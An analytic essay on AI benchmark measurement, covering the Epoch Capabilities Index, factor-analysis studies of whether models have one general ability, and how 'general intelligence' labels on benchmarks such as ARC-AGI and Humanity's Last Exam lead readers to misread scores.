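Epoch AI uses the correlations to produce a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Overview* describes the ECI as a "general capability" scale that combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test. The scale is useful because benchmarks saturate quickly, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common.

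The index gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

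Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose an older model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, the model is about 14 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 4 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are about 18 points apart. A newer model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 60%, which puts it 4 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 22 above the easy one's. The formula then predicts that it would score 90% on the easy benchmark.

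Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The units are arbitrary, and the spacing depends on the formula. *General capability*, an essay on how to chart AI progress, compares this to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

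The formula has only one C for each model, so it would produce a single number even for models with several unrelated strengths. The evidence for a single ability is therefore how well the formula fits, not the existence of the index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the predicted scores match the real ones very well. However, the first principal component accounted for only about half the variance in the same data. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

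### One factor or three?

An early study of language models found several abilities instead of one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a project that tested many models on the same tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors gave the best balance between fit and simplicity, and together they explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text).

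The three factors also differed in how they related to the models' training. Models with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). It's hard to see how one ability could produce both results. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups.

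Most later studies, which tested more models, have found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), attributed 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests to a general factor, although they needed a weaker second factor to fit the data well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

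Not all of these researchers interpret the factor as intelligence. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac prefer to call it general achievement, because it looks more like accumulated knowledge than skill with new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the factor as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which may be testing the same thing.

### Do the labels on benchmarks name separate things?

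Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 about capabilities and 39 about safety. The models whose sizes are public range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Benchmark builders describe their aims in inconsistent terms, so Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks under eleven broader labels, such as "reasoning", "knowledge", "refusal" and "bias".

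They then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, the ranking seemed to depend on whether models gave answers in the expected format.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, as they should if the labels refer to separate traits. But their rankings were often just as similar to those of capability benchmarks with a different label, and only summarization was distinct from the other capabilities.

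Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks where each answer was either right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways. One method gave each model a single trait that governed both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate trait for each benchmark. They compared the predictions by AUC, which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with separate traits.

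| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

If knowledge and reasoning were separate abilities, separate traits should have helped most when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other tested reasoning. Instead, they helped slightly less for those pairs than for pairs of reasoning benchmarks.

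Two benchmarks with the same safety label ("bias", "refusal" or "safety detection") often had a correlation near or below zero, so a model's rank on one bias benchmark may be a poor predictor of its rank on another. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, sometimes negatively, with capability benchmarks than with others that shared their label. One of them, WMDP, treats knowledge that could help someone make weapons as unsafe, so a model that knows more science will tend to look less safe. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also found that safety has more than one dimension. Across eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, a single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77%. A model's truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly it refused requests.

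Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't correlate, so they don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They give the Apgar score as an example of a useful total whose parts needn't correlate. Some safety labels also worked as intended. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and the evidence for separate traits was stronger for these pairs than for any others.

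### Scoring format and the case of BBQ

Benchmark scores can also correlate because the benchmarks grade answers in the same way. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks labelled "reasoning", "comprehension" and "refusal" and tested whether a shared label or a shared format better predicted a high correlation. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers that another AI model judged. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138). When they divided the benchmarks only into AI-judged and all others, format had an effect of 0.526 and sharing a label no longer predicted higher correlations.

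The second result is weaker than it looks because all the AI-judged benchmarks in this comparison were about refusal, so a correlation between two of them could come from the judging or from the subject. Only one refusal benchmark used another format. It was multiple-choice and grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks, which points to format. A separate comparison of bias benchmarks also points to format, because a model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on a different one.

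A benchmark's name can also be misleading. In one question from BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the passage supports. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Three years earlier, Burnell and colleagues had also found BBQ among their reasoning tasks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

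The main findings held when Desai and colleagues separately analysed models from before and after October 2024. But the study can't show that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability. They limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left models no room to write out their reasoning and may have made some reasoning tests more like tests of recall. They also note that they didn't remove the general factor before comparing labels. Even distinct abilities may be inseparable in the data if every new model is better at both.

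### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the correlations. One is an underlying general capability, "akin to IQ in humans". The other is that companies try to make each new model better at many things, doing largely separate work on each, for example by buying training data for one domain after another.

An invented example shows how well the second explanation can account for correlated scores. Suppose a company has one team improving its models' answers on tenancy law and another improving their answers on income tax. The teams share no data or methods, and each raises the score in its subject by about 10 points a year. The next table gives the scores of six yearly models and how far each score is above or below a straight line fitted to that subject's six scores.

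| Year | Tenancy law | Distance from trend | Income tax | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | +1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 37 | −3 | 33 | +3 |
| 3 | 52 | +2 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | +2 | 46 | −4 |
| 5 | 67 | −3 | 56 | −4 |
| 6 | 81 | +1 | 75 | +5 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.97 and a rank correlation of exactly 1, and the first principal component would account for 99% of their variance. But the scores rise together only because both teams kept working, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age. The teams' work was unrelated by design, and once the trend is subtracted from each set of scores, the correlation is zero.

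Researchers can estimate how much of the correlation comes from release date by removing the trend over time. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhu used a related measure on newer models and found a drop from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 points. Release date therefore seems to explain part of the general factor, but much of it remains. Among models of the same age, those that are better at one thing still tend to be better at others.

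The remaining correlation could still come from separate work in each domain, because some companies have far more money than others and can pay for better training in law, tax and medicine all at once. They can also build larger models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an earlier set of scores was mostly a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for size. This doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a larger model might have more of one general ability or more of many separate ones.

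The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested a third possibility in 1916, as an alternative to Spearman's g. Each test may draw on many small skills, some of which other tests also use. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills that matter equally, and every test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests will share about 36 skills, which gives them a correlation of about 0.6 without any general ability. Language models could easily work like this, since reading a question carefully helps with both a tenancy problem and a tax problem.

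Epoch AI has some evidence for each of its two explanations. Two findings support a general capability. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that developers probably didn't train them on, and they do a large programming task nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries supports the separate work explanation, because it would be less necessary if improvement in one area carried over fully to the rest.

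Epoch AI also found a weak second component in its benchmark data, which it named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. These models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which seems to match what Anthropic was working on. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the lead in software engineering has lasted, while the gap in mathematics may be closing. Both explanations are probably partly true, but correlations can't show how much each contributes.

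### How the choice of models and tests changes the factor

A general factor describes a particular set of models on a particular set of tests, and it can change a great deal when either set changes. Suppose Model A scores 90 on medicine labels and 60 on tenancy law, while Model B scores 70 and 80. With only these two models, the correlation between the two subjects is −1. Adding an old model that scores 10 on both raises the correlation to +0.87, even though the first two models' scores are the same, because most of the variation is now between the old model and the other two.

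Real comparisons have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that one of its measures, METR's time horizon, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Someone choosing between this month's assistants is comparing much more similar models, and the general factor may be weaker among them. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, but the result shows that a single figure for the general factor would be misleading.

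The choice of tests matters as much, because researchers can't find a factor for an ability they don't test. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came from tests of predicting ordinary text, which the later studies of chat models mostly left out. Similarly, a set of benchmarks without a memory test couldn't reveal the gap between GPT-5's mathematics and its long-term memory. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the one-factor and three-factor results partly to test sets that cover too little of what models can do.

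Some differences remain even among academic subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated a separate ability for each of 56 subjects and compared it with a general one. If we picture these abilities as arrows, the typical subject's was about 6 degrees away from the general one, but the most distant was about 49 degrees away. A single score would describe most of the subjects well but a few badly.

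### Whether correlation makes the general claim true

Because scores are correlated, a model's results on some benchmarks do give a good prediction of its result on another. Zhu tested this with four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. For each one, Zhu predicted models' scores from their average on the other eleven benchmarks, and the predictions accounted for 77% of the variance.

Using several factors instead of one average raised the figure to 81%. The improvement was small and reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. But it appeared even though the standard statistical test had found only one factor worth keeping. So finding only one factor doesn't mean the remaining differences between benchmarks are just noise.

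Correlated scores can help predict a model's results on other benchmarks, but they don't establish whether the benchmarks measure one general ability. The correlations are compatible with one trait, many separately trained skills, or overlapping skills. Epoch AI acknowledges that, to a first approximation, benchmark scores would look the same whether or not there was a single underlying ability.

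Which explanation is correct matters when someone changes a model or asks it to do something new. Suppose a developer trains a model on all of English housing law, and its tenancy score rises by 20 points. If a single ability caused both the tenancy and tax scores, and the training improved that ability, the tax score should rise too. If the training improved only the model's knowledge of housing law, the tax score may not change. We can't predict which will happen from the correlation across past models, because their developers were improving everything at once.

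The same problem affects predictions about unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that haven't leaked into their training data and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. That would be much better evidence of a general ability than another pair of correlated mathematics benchmarks. The test is hard to run because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a given model.

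### Whether correlation undermines choosing questions by domain

The objection is right that a tenancy score is often evidence about other subjects, but a score can be evidence of something without measuring it. A shoe shop that measures customers' feet also gets good evidence of their heights, because tall people tend to have big feet. The shop is still measuring feet, and a shoe size estimated from height would be no use to a customer who wants shoes that fit.

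Correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. In the invented example, tenancy law and income tax ranked the six models in the same order, yet the fourth model got 62% on tenancy law and 46% on income tax. A household that asks about its tax return needs to know that the model gets more than half of such questions wrong, which neither the model's rank nor a general score would show.

Even with a rank correlation of 0.68, two benchmarks would put two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time, assuming scores roughly follow a bell curve. Zhu's predictions of domain scores from a single average typically missed by a little under half a standard deviation. If tenancy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across models, that would be an error of nearly 5 points. This may be accurate enough for a rough comparison, but someone choosing a model for tenancy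 advice would do better to test models on tenancy questions.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders could save money by testing a few tasks for each broad ability. That makes sense for estimating those abilities. But the builder of the household benchmark shouldn't drop income tax just because its scores correlate with those for tenancy law, since families would still need answers about tax.

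The objection therefore doesn't rule out domains defined by subject matter. "Tenancy law" describes what the questions are about, and it remains accurate however closely the scores correlate with scores on medicine labels. If the builder renamed two of her domains "legal reasoning" and "medical knowledge", she would be claiming that they are separate abilities. She would then need to show that her legal scores correlate more strongly with other tests of legal reasoning than with tests of medical knowledge. Desai and colleagues couldn't find that kind of separation between reasoning and knowledge in general, so she shouldn't assume it for her own benchmark.

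She would also have to rule out the format as an explanation. If an AI judge scored her legal questions but her medical questions were multiple choice, the two sets could rank models differently for that reason alone. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so she could run her questions on some of the same models and check which existing benchmarks hers most resembles.

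## What does the "general intelligence" label cost when results are read?

If the household builder renames "tenancy law" as "legal reasoning", she makes a broader claim that she may be unable to support. Other builders have gone much further by presenting a collection of tasks as a test of general ability. In 2021, Raji and colleagues criticized this practice in detail.

### The museum of everything

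In the book, a 1974 Sesame Street story, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. One room holds things you find on a wall, another holds carrots, and a third is called "The Tall Hall". When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

Raji and colleagues compare this museum to two well-known benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet tests whether systems can recognize objects in a huge collection of labelled photographs. GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE, test systems on sets of language tasks.

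Raji and colleagues first criticize the benchmarks' builders for choosing tasks haphazardly. ImageNet's builders took their categories almost unchanged from 12 branches of WordNet, a database of English words made in another field for another purpose. The categories range from particular breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's builders asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for reasons such as licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement, which left eight or nine tasks. Raji and colleagues argue that the builders of a real test of general ability would have chosen tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability.

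The second criticism is that builders present data from particular places as if its origin didn't matter. About 45% of the images in a 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States and 1% from China. GLUE tests only English. Raji and colleagues write that a claim to generality "will often act as cover" for builders who don't report such limits.

Their third criticism is that researchers chase small improvements on a benchmark and lose sight of the problem behind it, while companies quote the results in advertisements. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better.

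A finite collection can represent something far larger than itself, as 400 well-chosen questions can represent the many thousands that households ask, so the museum comparison is too broad if we take it literally. Grover's museum fails because nobody can say what population its rooms sample, which is also why Raji and colleagues say that adding more rooms wouldn't help. GLUE was reasonable as a list of problems that language researchers found interesting, and Raji and colleagues accept that it can show how well a model handles the tasks it includes. They object to calling the result general language understanding.

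They wrote about claims to general ability within one field, such as vision or language, and deliberately left out artificial general intelligence. A claim about intelligence as a whole covers all those fields, so the population is even harder to define.

### What builders claimed and what others made of it

In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. Microsoft said this "marks an important milestone toward general AI", as quoted by Raji and colleagues. SuperGLUE had eight tasks, all in English. Four tested answering questions, two tested judging whether one statement follows from another, one tested the meanings of words, and one tested what words refer to.

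The SuperGLUE paper had described its eight tasks as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding. Microsoft then extended the claim from language understanding to general AI.

Microsoft may have been right, because it claimed only progress, and language models have since become far more general. But the score couldn't show this in 2021. Readers would have needed evidence that models with higher SuperGLUE scores were also better at tasks quite unlike those in SuperGLUE.

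Humanity's Last Exam makes a more careful claim, despite its name. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, on subjects such as ancient scripts and the anatomy of hummingbirds. Its builders, quoted in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), said a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The same article reports that some commentators still said benchmarks like this one chart a path to AGI or even superintelligence.

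Critics have also left out the builders' caveat. Branford and Kraft, in a passage about benchmarks that contribute to myths about AI, quote the first half of that sentence but not the half about AGI. People repeat a benchmark's name whenever they repeat its score, but they have to go back to the paper to find the caveat.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, but models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, so the score is some evidence even for a writer choosing a model, though much weaker evidence than a test of writing. The Sydney article goes too far the other way when it concludes that someone whose work involves writing or customer service can learn almost nothing from the score about which model to use.

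### Reading too much into a high score

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced "a new generation of intelligence" and listed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of computer games without instructions.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many outlets, including Constantin's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested on the Standard harness, while Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, which lets a model keep its hidden reasoning. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so its like-for-like lead was about 55 points, not 92. That is still a large improvement, but about 37 points of the reported gap came from the change of software.

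The software mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the more generous harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard one. Readers who take the score as a fact about the model's intelligence have no reason to ask about the harness or the effort setting, but they might if they took it as a record of how the model did at some games under certain conditions.

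The headline of Constantin's article corrects one misreading but encourages another by calling the result an "AGI score". ARC-AGI-3 gives a score for finishing levels efficiently, not a score for AGI, and the "AGI" in the headline comes from the test's name.

Constantin also writes that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9%, which seems unfair. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman said people may one day look back on Astra as the start of an era. He didn't say that Astra had passed a test of AGI. The launch page also listed results in mathematics, computer security and professional work, so ARC-AGI-3 was at most one reason among several.

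### Reading too much into a low score

People also draw conclusions about intelligence from failure. They did both with OpenAI's o3 model within a few months.

Before releasing o3, OpenAI reported a vast improvement on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, some researchers saw this as a breakthrough towards AGI. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagreed: "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird."

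Then, in April 2025, ARC Prize reported that o3 at its medium setting had scored about 3% on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where ordinary people averaged 60%. A commentator on an internet forum took this as clear evidence that the best AI models fell far short of human-level general intelligence. The commentator also argued that a human-level score would not have been evidence of human-level intelligence, and saw no reason to expect AGI within five years.

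It was sound to infer that o3 lacked some ability that people have, because people could do something o3 couldn't, at least at that setting. (At its highest setting it mostly timed out or gave no answer, so nobody knew how well it might have done.) The mistake was to take the 3% score to mean that o3 had come a thirtieth of the way to human intelligence and that the rest would take correspondingly long. In December 2026, Faisal reported that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition had scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

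Whatever caused that rise, a score of 3% told readers very little about how soon models would solve the puzzles.

o3 could solve many of the easier puzzles and hardly any of the harder ones. These two results seem to conflict only if we treat both as measurements of one quantity called general intelligence.

A low score can also result from how the builders picked their questions. Humanity's Last Exam tested every candidate question on leading models and discarded those that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. Suppose the household builder did the same with Model A, discarding the 300 questions the model got right. If Model A gave the same answers again, it would score 0% on the remaining 100, although it would know just as much about medicine labels as before.

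This is a reasonable way to make a hard exam, and the builders described what they did. The 2.7% score shows only that the questions were too hard for GPT-4o, which is why they were chosen. But because the test has "humanity" in its name, the score looks like a comparison between machines and people.

### When two models tie

Results that Epoch AI published in November 2026 go against the idea that two models with the same benchmark score are about equally useful. Someone who believes that a benchmark measures one general trait will expect them to be.

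Epoch AI's staff turned some of their regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, into tasks for AI models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and that they judge the results by the standards they apply to people. In the first round, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

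*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

These tasks come from a single research group, and another employer might find a different gap or none. The result is also compatible with the strong correlations between benchmarks, which still allow many exceptions. But an employer who relied on the index alone would have seen little reason to prefer either model, although the choice mattered a good deal for this work.

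Hong and colleagues attribute part of the difference between models' benchmark scores and their performance in real work to the use of easily graded tasks and to training for the test. They add that benchmark builders often design their tests to distinguish new models from old ones, not to compare models with people.

Even on benchmarks alone, an overall score can lead a programmer to choose the model that scores lower on software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks Epoch AI's index down by domain. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

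Any total score can hide differences between its parts, whether or not the benchmark is called "general". GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 named domains, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in a headline of *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra "takes the crown" overall but is bad at software engineering. Listing the domains makes this weakness easier to find, but readers who look only at which model won will still miss it.

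The label gives readers a reason not to look at the results for individual domains. If 166 measures one underlying capability, a lower result in software engineering looks like noise around it. But if 166 is an average across domains that someone chose, the information is in the separate domain results.

### Nearly always right

A score of 97% doesn't show whether the errors are spread thinly across all kinds of question or concentrated in a few. It also doesn't show whether a model that answers correctly today will do so tomorrow. Readers can therefore mistake such a score for near mastery.

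*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question several times, and counted a family as reliably solved only if the model got every variant right on every try.

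The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. But on average they reliably solved only 85.8% of the families (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

The models made all their errors on a few kinds of question. With four tries at each of four variants, a model has to give 16 correct answers to get a whole family right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The real figure was much higher, so the errors must have clustered. Roughly 3% of all answers were wrong, and they all fell within about 14% of the families, so around one answer in five was wrong in those families.

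Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The average score therefore probably understates how reliable a model is on written questions and overstates how reliable it is at reading photographs.

The figures aren't an estimate of how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the builders kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required "Shock Value", their term for a failure that would look absurd from a model otherwise so capable.

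A model's failure to count mugs shocks only readers who expected a system that can do research mathematics to be able to count mugs too. That expectation is reasonable for people, but the word "intelligence" encourages readers to apply it to models. A plain description, such as "98% on these research mathematics problems", at least doesn't imply that the model can count mugs.

### Arguments about a word

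When models saturated MNIST, researchers could conclude that machines read handwritten digits well, but when models saturate a test with "AGI" in its name, people start arguing about what AGI is.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI. Marcus denied that Astra's score was proof, "despite the name of the task". Bauschard settled on the term "proto-AGI".

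People can agree about every score and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because they may define AGI differently. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, gives OpenAI's long-standing definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Learning unfamiliar games quickly is clearly relevant to ARC Prize's definition but is only indirect evidence for OpenAI's, since little economically valuable work consists of playing games without instructions. Testing systems on more games would not settle which definition to use.

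The meaning of AGI has also shifted. Science News reports that the term first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including physical jobs such as making coffee. As robotics lagged, many people narrowed it to tasks done at a computer, and later to only the economically valuable ones. A score that supports a claim of AGI under one definition may therefore do little to support it under a later one.

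The argument has some value, because whether machines can do most paid work is an important question, and a dispute over definitions can help people see that they have been asking different questions. But the argument takes attention away from matters that people could settle by testing. Marcus thought the key question about Astra was how robust its way of working out the rules of a game would prove, and people can investigate that without a definition of AGI.

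If every model answered all 400 household questions correctly, the builder would only have to decide whether the questions still resembled the ones households ask, and write new ones if they didn't.

### Who asks what is in the test?

A parent who would ask why a list of household subjects omits childcare is less likely to ask that about an intelligence test.

Artificial Analysis publishes an "Intelligence Index" that many people use to compare models. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists nine tests in four groups: knowledge work, coding, science and "general". It also lists 14 older tests under "legacy evaluations", including GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam. The index therefore reflects a chosen set of tests, which the company changes as models improve. Artificial Analysis discloses this on the page, so readers can check which tests the index includes.

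Readers who see only the number can be misled when the list changes. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from a small French site that checks claims about AI, reports that comparisons of the two models in September put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead by 66 to 61 on this index. Those scores came from an outdated version of the index, and both models scored 53 on the version that was current at the time.

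Fable's score fell 13 points and Astra's fell 8 because someone replaced some of the index's tests. Neither model had changed. A reader who takes the index as a measure of intelligence would wrongly conclude that both models had become less intelligent. The reader can notice this mistake only by treating the score as the result of a particular list of tests.

GDPx deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Kan and colleagues think a benchmark for the most advanced models should cover the fields where those models will have the most impact. They say other builders were wrong to choose domains by their share of the economy. Because they defend their list in public, readers can scrutinize it. A civil servant may disagree with the choice, but she knows that the benchmark leaves out her work and why.

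Builders can also choose questions carelessly under modest names, but a plain name makes a bad choice easier for outsiders to spot.

### Is the label to blame?

All these problems have occurred with benchmarks that have ambitious names or descriptions, but that doesn't show that the names caused them. Many of the same misreadings occur with benchmarks that don't mention intelligence.

The name of the American bar exam, for example, refers only to admission to the legal profession. In March 2023, *Forbes* reported that GPT-4 had outscored 90% of people taking it, which Branford and Kraft cite as a case of journalists repeating benchmark scores. Two years later, according to *Science News*, models still routinely made things up when writing legal briefs. Readers had inferred legal ability from the score themselves, because people who pass the bar exam can usually do legal work.

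Kelly and colleagues limited Humanity's First Exam to single questions and said that it measures consistency on elementary tasks. But Rojas (2026) wrote in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the benchmark's results "reshuffle who gets called the most dependable AI on the market". Someone choosing a model to run a payroll for a month would need evidence about long tasks, which the benchmark leaves out by design.

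ImageNet is a less clear case. Its name sounds modest, and most of its categories are animals and ordinary objects. But its builders described it as covering the image world more comprehensively than anything before, and one of them later called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". According to Raji and colleagues, people often cite progress on it as progress towards general-purpose AI. The builders' descriptions may have encouraged this reading, as an ambitious name would have.

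Commercial incentives explain a lot of overreading, whatever a benchmark is called. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024 and found that commercial and competitive pressures strongly shape how people use benchmarks. Scores are central to launching and marketing models. The review cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. European regulators also expect to use benchmarks when they decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so a misreading can affect regulation as well as advertising.

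Branford and Kraft describe two cases from companies' marketing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI promoted o3 partly with its score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without disclosing that it had paid for the benchmark's development. It had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. FrontierMath's name describes its contents plainly, but readers couldn't have learned about the funding from it. They also couldn't have learned from any description of Llama 4's benchmarks that several models had taken them.

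A leaderboard encourages readers to look for a winner, and so to treat a one-point lead as a difference in quality. The household totals of 75% and 74% would mislead readers in this way whatever the benchmark was called.

The label's effect is easiest to see when other pressures are the same. When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced three near-perfect scores: 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, and 100% on a security test called ExploitBench. But Constantin called the ARC-AGI-3 result OpenAI's "AGI number", and ARC Prize and Marcus then explained why a near-perfect score was not proof of AGI, an explanation that the builders of a security test would not normally need to give.

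Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because ARC Prize both named its test for general intelligence and designed it to track general intelligence. Readers may have been responding to the design.

Researchers could separate the two by showing the household results to two groups of people, telling one group that the results came from a test of general intelligence and the other that they came from 400 questions on four subjects. Both groups would then predict how the models would do on first aid, which neither model has been tested on, and the researchers would compare the predictions with the real scores. Raji and colleagues argued from examples and ran no such experiment, and none of the cases above comes from one, so it is plausible but unproven that the label itself misleads readers.

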